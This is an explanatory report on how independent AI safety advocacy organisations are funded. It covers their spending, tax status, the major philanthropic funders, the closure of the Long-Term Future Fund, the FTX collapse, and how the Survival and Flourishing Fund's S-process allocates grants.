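# How independent AI safety advocacy organisations are funded

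## What are independent AI safety advocacy organisations, and what do they spend money on?

AI safety advocacy organisations work mainly to change public opinion, company conduct or law so that advanced AI does less harm. Most are small non-profits, and several of the best known were founded in 2023 or 2024. The harms they worry about range from deepfakes to human extinction. Some of their demands are modest, such as that a company test its models for dangerous abilities. Others are far-reaching, such as an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people.

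Technical safety research differs from advocacy, though the two often share donors. Researchers study how AI systems behave and how to make them safer, and they produce papers, tests and software. Advocates write briefings and draft laws, organise protests and run adverts, and their success depends on other people acting. Research groups can be much larger than most advocacy groups. FAR.AI, a technical research organisation, secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

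AI companies and their investors also lobby, often for lighter rules, using business revenue or private fortunes. A prominent example is Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of candidates and discloses its donors. By spring 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Fortune (2025) reported that the network is modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent $10 million in 2024 against one candidate in California's Senate primary.

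### Four kinds of group

Protest and volunteer networks are the easiest to join. PauseAI, which wants to pause development of the most advanced AI, started as a volunteer group and became a Dutch foundation in February 2024. Its members hold protests, hand out leaflets and write to politicians. PauseAI US, a separate organisation with the same demand, describes its work as half movement-building and half lobbying. Stop AI goes further and practises civil disobedience. Ben and Severin, two volunteers who compared such groups in 2025, judged PauseAI the best equipped to absorb new members. Crowds are still small. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a March 2026 march on Anthropic's San Francisco office.

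Professional campaign groups rely on paid staff and set themselves targets. ControlAI, which works mainly in Britain and the United States, seeks a ban on superintelligence. It briefs legislators one at a time, then asks each to sign a public statement. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) reports that a team of fewer than 15 people won more than 110 supporters in the UK Parliament. Encode, which began as an organisation of high school and college students, covers a broader set of AI harms. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

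Policy shops work in capitals such as Washington and Brussels. They write model bills, answer government consultations and talk to legislative staff, and they rarely hold rallies. Americans for Responsible Innovation is one example in Washington. The Center for AI Policy, which published a model bill in 2024, was another.

Watchdogs such as The Midas Project track changes in AI companies' safety policies and campaign against companies they think are cutting corners. The Midas Project told potential donors in late 2024 that in its first months it had pressed an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous capabilities and had helped lead a petition against OpenAI. The startup responded with an acceptable use policy, which was less than the campaign had asked for.

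Some organisations fit more than one of these kinds. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, runs media campaigns, employs policy staff and gives grants to other groups. It published one of these grants, $200,000 for PauseAI US, in May 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *PauseAI US*, 2026). Some people also hold roles in more than one group. In 2024 the board of PauseAI US included Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, and Joep Meindertsma, who chairs the Dutch PauseAI foundation.

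### What "independent" means

A group counts as independent if no AI company owns it or supplies most of its money. Some groups set a stricter rule. The Midas Project refuses direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, as well as gifts from those companies' leaders. The Future of Life Institute says on its *Finances* page that it refuses money from Big Tech, all AI companies and all governments.

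These rules still leave gaps. The Midas Project's wording covers companies and their leaders, but not ordinary employees or former staff who kept their shares. FLI's covers only companies, which matters because Elon Musk, whose AI company is on FLI's list of refused donors, paid for FLI's first grant programme soon after FLI was founded.

An advocacy organisation can also be linked to the AI industry through its people, even without industry funding. The ControlAI Podcast's *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy* introduced Leahy as chief executive of Conjecture, an AI startup. ControlAI has since listed him as its US director. A shared leader is not a subsidy, but it is relevant to judging how separate a campaign is from the industry.

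Public First Action, an American non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, is harder to classify. Anthropic gave it $20 million, but the group deliberately keeps its donors undisclosed, as the trade magazine CIO Insider pointed out. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of its funding came from Anthropic, or whether it passes the test of not being mainly company-funded.

### What the money buys

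Independent AI safety advocacy organisations spend most of their money on staff. PauseAI US spent $249,095 in 2024, its first year as a legal entity, and $206,554 of that (83%) went on staff, according to its tax return as republished by Siviq, a website that compiles non-profit filings. The largest cost outside staff was accounting, at $19,138. The group spent $1,591 on travel and $1,105 on advertising. Accounting therefore cost about 17 times as much as advertising, even though the group's purpose is to reach the public. A new charity needs proper books whatever its size, so this cost weighs most on the smallest groups.

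Larger advocacy organisations can spend more on publicity than on staff. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025 and $5.0 million on payroll, according to its audited *Financial Statements*. It spent another $4.4 million on legal and professional fees, which probably include consultants as well as lawyers, and $1.7 million on travel and events. By contrast, the *2025 Budget* of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, allocates about £880,000 to employees and £183,000 to IT out of roughly £1.5 million, and has no line for advertising.

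Volunteer networks get more from their money by paying for expenses and small projects. PauseAI offers stipends to volunteers and microgrants to people who want to run an event or make a video, and it had put more than €40,000 into these microgrants by the time it published its funding plan. Google also gives it free advertising worth $10,000 a month. In the funding plan, PauseAI says it would use €200,000 to hire a social media director, a video maker and a web designer. With €600,000 it would add directors for campaigns, press and policy, and above €1.2 million it would fund national chapters and hire a PR agency.

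ControlAI has published a plan for a much larger budget. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour propose about 18 full-time advocates to brief the US Congress, around six more for state legislatures, and $16 million a year for advertising space. They assume that a thousand YouTube ad views cost between $3 and $23, so $16 million would buy roughly 700 million to 5.3 billion views. The people who run the adverts would earn $100,000 to $200,000 each, and principal staff about $350,000. They call the $50 million total very rough and say it could be anything from $30 million to $80 million.

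The table gives yearly spending for groups of different sizes, including one research group for comparison. It also includes AISafety.com, an information hub that relies heavily on volunteers and does outreach but not campaigning. The site describes its costs on its *About us* page.

| Group | Main work | Spending | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Grants, media campaigns, policy | $46.2 million, of which $26.7 million was grants to others | 2025 | Future of Life Institute, audited accounts |
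| Center on Long-Term Risk | Research (for comparison) | About £1.5 million | 2025 | Center on Long-Term Risk, budget |
| PauseAI US | Protest and lobbying | $249,095 | 2024 | Siviq, tax return |
| AISafety.com | Information hub | About $100,000 | Typical year | *About us* |
| The Midas Project | Watchdog | Under $25,000 | Summer to late 2024 | The Midas Project, own statement |

Spending varies widely between organisations. Excluding its grants to others, FLI spent $19.5 million in 2025, nearly 80 times what PauseAI US spent in 2024. The small groups' figures are the oldest and come from start-up periods, so they are a poor guide to what those groups spend now. Spending by PauseAI and ControlAI is harder to compare. PauseAI's first financial year ran for more than 22 months, from February 2024 to the end of 2025, according to its *Legal Information*. ControlAI operates through one company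 in Britain and another in the United States, so either company's spending alone would understate the total.

### Why almost all of the income is gifts

PauseAI US took in $288,319 in 2024, all of it from contributions except $9 of investment income and $313 of miscellaneous income. FLI's only income in 2025 besides contributions was about $152,000 in interest.

Legislators don't pay for briefings, and nobody pays to see an advert about extinction. A safety law that works protects people whether or not they gave money, so no one has much reason to pay for it. AI companies are the businesses with the most direct stake in AI policy, but independent groups are trying to avoid their money. PauseAI sells merchandise as a sideline.

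Research groups have more to sell in principle, because companies and governments pay for tests and studies, but in practice the difference can be small. The Center on Long-Term Risk budgeted for £4,310 of other income in 2025, compared with almost £2 million in donations, grants and tax relief on gifts.

### The legal forms and the vocabulary of giving

Because these groups get nearly all their income from gifts, their tax status matters a great deal. Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after the section of the tax code that covers them. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may do only limited lobbying (in tax law, trying to influence specific legislation) and may not campaign in elections. FLI, PauseAI US and The Midas Project have this status. When The Midas Project obtained it in late 2024, Johnston called it a prerequisite for most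 mainstream philanthropic funders.

A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no tax deduction. ControlAI's *About Us* page lists its US organisation as a 501(c)(4). Miotti and his co-authors ask individuals to get in touch only if they are considering giving $100,000 or more, because ControlAI is not set up to take smaller gifts. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, founder Holly Elmore recounts that she was able to leave her job before PauseAI US legally existed, thanks to gifts of roughly $400 to $10,000 from people who didn't need a deduction.

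A project without charitable status can use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages tax-deductible donations on the project's behalf, usually for a fee. PauseAI US reported paying its fiscal sponsors a percentage of donations.

Some donors give through a private foundation, a charity whose money comes from one or a few sources, often a single family. Private foundations face stricter rules than other charities on paying for lobbying. A charity with one dominant donor isn't necessarily a private foundation. FLI received 99% of its 2025 revenue from one donor but isn't classed as one, because it falls under a separate tax category for charities that support other charities. Other donors use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity and is easier to run than a foundation. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and recommends grants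 later. Legally, that money has already gone to charity, and sponsors normally grant it only to other charities, so a 501(c)(4) can't receive most of it.

Grants also differ in how much they restrict the recipient's spending. A general support grant isn't tied to a particular project, so the group can spend it on rent, salaries or whatever else it needs. ControlAI's entry in the lobby register of the German Bundestag (2026), filed from a Washington address, lists one such gift for 2025, of between €110,001 and €120,000, from a donor called Secure Future Research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Our Funding* that it received a far larger general support grant, $22.7 million, from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Three months earlier, the same funder had given it $600,000 solely for computing costs.

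Runway is how long a group could keep operating on the money it already has. It depends on spending as much as on savings, so a volunteer network can last a long time on very little. PauseAI, for example, described its spending as very low when it had about €90,000 in the bank. The Midas Project had one full-time employee and about $50,000 in late 2024, including grants it had yet to receive. Johnston estimated its runway at about a year and said he might rather close the organisation than keep it at that size indefinitely.

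## Which large funders pay for AI safety work, and which of them pay for advocacy?

A few large funders supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and one of them gives more than all the others combined. Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a donation platform, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving at $409 million in 2025, or 72% of the roughly $566 million given by all the funders in its main table. The estimates for 2026 total about $1.85 billion. Coefficient's share would fall to 54% because some of the other funders are increasing their giving even faster.

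These totals don't separate advocacy from research. The closest figure is for Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, which directed more than $140 million in 2025, according to the funder's job advert *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. That sum also covers research, training and technical work such as model evaluations, so advocacy got only part of it.

The table shows the largest funders, using Manifund's figures for all except the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose 2025 figure comes from its own accounts.

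| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Takes applications? | Pays for advocacy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Some open calls, none for AI policy | Yes, mainly policy groups |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No | No published list of AI grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Only in occasional calls, none open now | Policy work; campaigning unclear |
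| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | By email, but it answers few | AI governance; campaigning unclear |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | No | Policy institutes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes | Yes, including efforts to restrict AI |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | No | Mostly undisclosed |
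| Future of Life Institute | $26.7 million | No figure | Only from media creators | Yes, including a protest group |

### How solid the figures are

Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists, one for its AI fund ($324.3 million) and one for a fund that covers global catastrophic risks more generally ($85.0 million). Some of the $85.0 million may have gone to causes other than AI, but the lists also omit some grants, and that error looks larger. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that technical AI safety alone received $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, while the public list for the whole AI fund shows only 189 grants.

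Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives another total for 2025, $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the groups that employ them). Adding the policy team's $140 million would give about $491 million, but the two sums may overlap because the policy team also funds some information security. The $409 million figure is probably too low, but nobody outside Coefficient can say by how much.

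Coefficient Giving's staff have given figures of about $1 billion for three different categories of 2026 funding. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance work, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The job advert gives about the same sum for AI and biosecurity together. By September, Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. It committed $352 million of that in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

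A commitment can cover several years, so grantees will spend less in 2026 than Coefficient commits. Coefficient's renewal for Epoch AI, for example, is worth $68 million over three years.

The other 2026 estimates are weaker. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, once gave a $200 million target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated roughly $350 million for the year, about $150 million more than that target. It doubled the rise in a running total on Longview's website, which had gone from $89 million to $266 million in about six months.

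Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, says its $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, plans to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026. Its goal for 2027 is to make $100 million in grants, so the 2026 figure may include money raised but not yet given out. Manifund's $40 million figure for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) comes from private communications, while the estimate in Manifund's own grants database is $25 million.

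The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The $250 million in the table is an extrapolation from that figure. By 1 November the foundation hadn't published a list of those grants. Funders also don't always pay what they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once promised $20 million a year for AI safety. The promise is no longer on its website, and Manifund believes the fund never paid the money.

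### Money counted twice, and donors counted twice

Funders also fund each other, so some dollars appear in the totals more than once. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025. BlueDot began making its own grants at scale in 2026, and Manifund lists those separately at $11 million. AISTOF made $1.75 million of grants through Manifund's platform in 2025, about 30% of the $5.9 million Manifund reports as its own total. These overlaps are small next to Coefficient's budget, so removing them would barely change the combined total.

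Several funders share the same donors, which makes it harder for a group to diversify its income. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient. He also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, 46% of the recommended total, and he backs Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for distributing grants. A group with money from all three could still depend heavily on him.

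### Coefficient Giving's position on advocacy

Coefficient Giving pays for advocacy, but mostly advocacy aimed at officials. In a job advert, it listed "policy research and advocacy" as part of its AI governance portfolio and sought a political strategist with experience of running or funding issue campaigns, and someone who could build support for AI governance in both American parties. It does little advocacy itself. Its AI teams pay other organisations to develop policies and argue for them, and those organisations sometimes take opposing positions.

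A few of Coefficient's grants have "advocacy" in their titles. The *Scientific innovation tools and techniques* page of Open Philanthropy's grants database lists $2.32 million to Global Shield for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". The database's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* page lists a grant with the same title to Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity. Both recipients work on government policy. Coefficient was also an early supporter of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. None of the three is a mass-membership or protest group.

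Muehlhauser has given his personal view of the reasoning behind such choices in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a collection of his short posts. He calls a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing AI risk, and he encourages people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to make that case loudly and repeatedly. But he thinks public argument has limited effect while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused few deaths. He believes most concrete progress has come from people working behind the scenes for years on measures such as export controls on chips and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

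That argument supports spending mostly on policy work, but it doesn't justify giving public campaigns nothing. If political will is what's missing, someone has to create it, and legislative briefings may not be enough. Muehlhauser himself says public argument may be necessary. At the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy was spending most of its AI money on basic research and training people, and comparatively little on groups that pressed for specific measures.

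Another reason for the imbalance is that advocacy can do more harm when it fails. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* points out that a failed research project usually just wastes money, whereas failed advocacy can make AI policy partisan or lock in a bad law. The post still calls for more advocacy, arguing that the risk from AI is urgent enough to justify some bad bets.

Party politics also limits the giving. Good Ventures told Coefficient that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser described the boundary as fuzzy and said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions. He argued that the shortage was of good projects. A critic in the same discussion replied that those other donors turn down most of what Coefficient recommends, so a refusal by Good Ventures still reduces the money available.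 Both points can be true, since a donor may have money set aside for conservative advocacy and still reject the particular group that applies.

Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced in July that Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, would take over responsibility for US AI policy from Muehlhauser. Watney writes that philanthropy's task is to build capable institutions, with well-vetted ideas ready for use and thoughtful people to debate them. That sounds more like a think tank than a street campaign, although his team was still hiring when he wrote it.

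### Why a campaign group can't simply apply

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited applications for AI governance projects from individuals and organisations anywhere in the world, with a deadline of 25 January 2026. The call has since closed. Muehlhauser explained that his team wanted to spend its time finding gaps, recruiting founders and helping them start new organisations, and didn't have enough staff to run the call as well.

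An existing campaign group now has few obvious ways to apply to Coefficient for funding. Coefficient still has an open call for training, which also covers media projects, and another for events. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million to start new organisations, but an existing group that wants to hire a second lobbyist doesn't fit that well. Such a group can send a general application to the team that funds training and fieldbuilding, or wait for a grantmaker to notice it.

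Even groups that Coefficient likes can wait for funding. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, challenged Muehlhauser's claim that money was going unspent for lack of grantmakers. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the fund assesses such groups with temporary evaluators. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want to diversify away from Coefficient and find money from other funders harder to get. He said that others could make good use of more money, but not good enough to meet Coefficient's bar, and that some are still in the queue. He also doubted that evaluators with more time would have made all of the fund's grants.

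His answer explains how a field with a billion-dollar funder can still have underfunded organisations, but it doesn't settle whether Coefficient's funding bar is set at the right level.

### The other large funders

Most of the other large funders also prefer to find their own grantees. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis do so mainly through their own research or contacts. AISTOF, which former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, has about one full-time staff member and no application form. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. A new advocacy group's contacts can therefore matter as much as the quality of its plan.

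It is harder to establish what these funders pay for than how much they give. Astralis names a few grantees, including the Institute for Law & AI's European team and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which work on policy and don't run mass campaigns. Longview says its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months but publishes no total for the fund. AISTOF says it has made more than 150 grants, but Manifund could itemise only 9% of the money it estimates AISTOF has given. Some of the other 91% may well have gone to advocacy, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

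The OpenAI Foundation's priorities within AI resilience are biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Work on model safety could include campaigns for stricter rules, but the foundation hasn't announced any grants for them. Schmidt Sciences, which gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, concentrates on academic research.

Smaller funders sometimes say more plainly what their grants pay for. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reports making five grants worth about $1.16 million in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). One gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for opinion polls, a newsroom and shared messaging to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. Another gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that coordinates about 130 organisations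 so that they don't all respond separately to the same event. Both grants pay for advocacy in a broad sense. The other three, about two-thirds of the money, support the testing of AI models.

A newer funder, the GTR AI Safety Fund, is unusually easy to apply to. Applicants send a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to reply within 21 days. German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. Its subjects include international agreements and the concentration of power, and its foundation has already supported The AI Whistleblower Initiative. Its €7 million to €17 million a year is far less than Coefficient spends, but it would still pay for many small advocacy groups.

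Mainstream foundations have started to give as well. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reported that ten of them had formed a coalition called Humanity AI, with $500 million to spend over five years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, as much as Macroscopic or Astralis expects for 2026. The MacArthur Foundation is a member. Many safety advocates share the coalition's aim of reducing AI developers' control over the technology, but the coalition is also concerned with AI's effects on daily life, so it may be a poor match for groups that campaign only about extinction.

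### How the Future of Life Institute became a funder with its own money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is unusual among these funders because it campaigns under its own name and also pays other campaigners. Elon Musk funded its first grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made what FLI calls a major unconditional contribution. FLI's finances page doesn't give the amount, but Politico reported in 2024 that the gift was worth about $665 million.

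Part of the gift serves as an endowment, a fund to draw on over many years, so FLI can plan campaigns and grants without persuading a new donor each time. Buterin has no role in its decisions. FLI raised little new money in 2025 and used these reserves to cover spending beyond its income.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't appear to hold the endowment in its own accounts. Its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 show total assets of only $6.3 million at the end of 2024. It spent another $46.2 million over the following year. All but about $87,000 of the $21.1 million in donations it received in 2024 came as investments, most of which it then sold. A related organisation probably holds Buterin's money and passes it on as FLI needs it.

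FLI's marketing and communications spending rose from $961,000 in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025. Over the same years, its grants to other organisations fell from $9.2 million to $7.3 million, then rose to $26.7 million. Manifund's list of funders leaves FLI out of the main table, but FLI's 2025 grants would have made it the fifth-largest funder on the list.

Most of the $26.7 million is missing from FLI's public list of grants. Manifund counts eight grants on the list for 2025, totalling $7.08 million. The largest is $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records the second largest, $1.95 million in general support for the association, a non-profit that tries to shape policy and promote research. FLI hasn't explained the remaining $19.6 million.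 It may have paid related organisations, published its list selectively or used different dates for the same grants.

Some of the grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes fund work aimed at public opinion. Its *2025 grants* include $1 million to HITRECORD, a company that develops films and television projects, to help the public understand AI's benefits and risks. Another grant supports "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", a project whose research is meant to win respect across the political spectrum. FLI also gave $200,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and most large funders have not publicly supported a group of that kind.

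FLI doesn't accept unsolicited requests for most of its grants. The exception is its Digital Media Accelerator, which funds people who make videos and other content about AI risk and takes applications at any time. This makes it easier for content creators to apply to FLI than for lobbying groups.

### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

Small projects lost an established funder in August 2026, when the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, had started the fund in 2017. The fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. Its giving had already fallen from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025.

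In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an outgoing manager gave several reasons for the closure. Other funders had set up large programmes for small grants, and the managers had other work they felt was more valuable. The manager also cited institutional friction. Grants to individuals, to companies, or for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy were legally complicated, risked CEA's reputation, and took up a disproportionate amount of time. The manager increasingly took CEA's limits into account when choosing what to consider.

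This account comes from one manager, who believed the others felt the same. It isn't evidence that charities can't fund advocacy. Most of the fund's grants caused CEA no trouble, and the manager thought CEA's caution was reasonable. But a small policy grant can need as much legal checking as a large one, so a fund that specialises in small grants has a strong reason to avoid policy grants.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. This may help some advocates, because Lightcone Commons can pay 501(c)(4) organisations as well as charities. The other $0.9 million went to a successor at CEA, the Transformative AI Fund. Policy-adjacent work remains within the fund's scope, and CEA is trying to make such work easier to fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the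 fund will make early, fast grants and tolerate failure. By 1 November, nearly three months after the fund's launch, none of its grants was public.

Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which supported both policy and research. The two closures mattered to ordinary donors who wanted an expert to choose for them. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the donation platform has removed Longview's fund and can't rely on its assessment of the old Long-Term Future Fund to judge the new one.

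### What happened when a large donor failed

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in an orderly way, with money left over and a successor in place, unlike FTX's Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, and the Future Fund gave away money from him and his colleagues. The fund launched in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other work on the long-term future. On 10 November its whole team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

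Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because the fund had promised them money it could no longer pay. Those that had been paid couldn't be sure it was safe to spend the money, because lawyers acting for a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover payments it made in its last months or years. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, later agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and the Future Fund in 2022. FTX's lawyers also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that had received $6.5 million.

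Other funders couldn't easily fill the gap. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining donor, paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields while it worked out how the loss affected its own plans, although it invited affected grantees to apply for help. One donor's failure therefore made another more cautious when groups most needed money, so a second funder in the same small field may protect a group less than it expects.

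The field still depends heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. According to its 2025 letter, Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes that year. Just over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount. Relying on one donor is risky even if the donor stays solvent. In 2024, Good Ventures declined to fund some areas that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore, such as whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration.

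Stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to an estimate cited in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, all causes together would receive nearly $40 billion a year. If even a small fraction went to advocacy groups, it would greatly increase their budgets and reduce their dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. But much of this wealth would be shares in two AI companies, so a fall in AI stocks could make many of the new donors poorer at once.

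## How do grant rounds decide who gets money?

A donor with millions to give away and no staff has to rely on other people to judge applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised this since 2019, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. For each of its last two main rounds, it recruited twelve part-time evaluators, asked them to express their opinions as numbers, and used software to calculate the grants from those numbers. Anyone can apply, and Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws and off-switches for AI, so the fund is an obvious place for an advocacy group to ask for a large grant.

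### The S-process, step by step

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", because the software lets people simulate many ways of delegating the money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), it works roughly like this:

1. Groups apply. The same form requests a smaller, faster grant, and a group that wins one is guaranteed a place in the main round.
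2. Each evaluator estimates how much good each further dollar would do at a group. The first dollar is usually worth the most, and the value falls to zero once the group couldn't use any more. Economists call such a curve a marginal utility function.
3. The evaluators discuss the applications with each other and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to express how much it is worth to let each of them direct more of the money.
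5. The software combines the two sets of curves into grant amounts, and the funder can make final changes.

Evaluators draw curves instead of voting because groups differ in how much money they can use. An evaluator might think a two-person group deserves its first $50,000 more than any other group in the round, but see no use in giving it another $500,000.

On a newer platform that also uses the S-process, participants take turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Mowshowitz is a blogger who has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds four times.

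For example, suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Asha and Carl, equally, so each directs $150,000 in steps of $50,000. Three groups have applied, and the table shows the points each evaluator gives to a group's first, second and third $50,000.

| Group | Asha's points | Carl's points |
|---|---|---|
| Research institute | 10, 8, 6 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Policy shop | 9, 7, 5 | 6, 5, 4 |
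| Protest network | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 1 |

Asha goes first and gives $50,000 to the research institute (10 points). Carl gives $50,000 to the protest network (8). Each then gives $50,000 to their best remaining option, which is the policy shop for Asha (9) and the protest network again for Carl (7). Asha then returns to the research institute (8). Carl values a third payment to the protest network at only 1 point, so he gives his last $50,000 to the policy shop, where a second payment is worth 5 points to him. Each group ends up with $100,000.

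The protest network got a third of the money even though Asha thought it was worth nothing. If the funder had averaged the two evaluators' points instead, the network's first $50,000 would have scored 4. The research institute and the policy shop would each have scored 7.5, 6 and 4.5 for their three payments, so they would have taken the whole budget. The result also depends on how much money the funder trusts each evaluator to direct. If Carl had directed only $50,000 and Asha the rest, the protest network would have received $50,000.

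According to its announcement, the fund intends its system to generally favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, rather than projects that all of them are. In 2025, for instance, the three evaluators on one panel accounted for $504,000 of the $516,000 recommended for Encode. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got a recommendation of $667,000 even though at least two evaluators publicly disowned it.

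A zero from one evaluator can't cancel another's enthusiasm. This helps unusual projects, including protest groups, that might never win over a committee, but it also means that a project most of the panel considers harmful can still get money. Evaluators could also cheat a little by pretending not to value a group they expect a colleague to fund, then spending the money elsewhere. Mowshowitz accepts that some gaming is possible but thinks other participants would easily notice it.

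The fund gives some weight to the average opinion by adding a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves. It accounted for $3.58 million of recommendations in 2025, about a tenth of the round.

### How little time each application gets

The precise-looking curves often rest on hurried opinions. Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), a guide for donors based partly on his evaluations, calls the process "highly time constrained". He worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025, but still couldn't seriously investigate every application that looked exciting and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

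An evaluator who spent one working day on each of the 88 grants in the 2025 round would have needed about four months, even without looking at any rejected applicants. The problem has also grown since Mowshowitz started in 2021, when he struggled to find worthy applications. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were even more, many from groups whose needs had outgrown what the round could give.

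Rules of thumb probably favour groups the evaluators already know. They may also hurt advocates more than researchers, since an evaluator can skim a paper in an hour but can't easily check whether a private briefing changed a legislator's mind. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a group is bad. Mowshowitz himself tells people giving large sums to do their own research.

### Speculation Grants

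Speculation Grants are small, fast grants made before the main round. Manifund reports that around 40 people, known as Speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants. Together they control about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. They work much like regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement from a budget that a donor or platform gives them.

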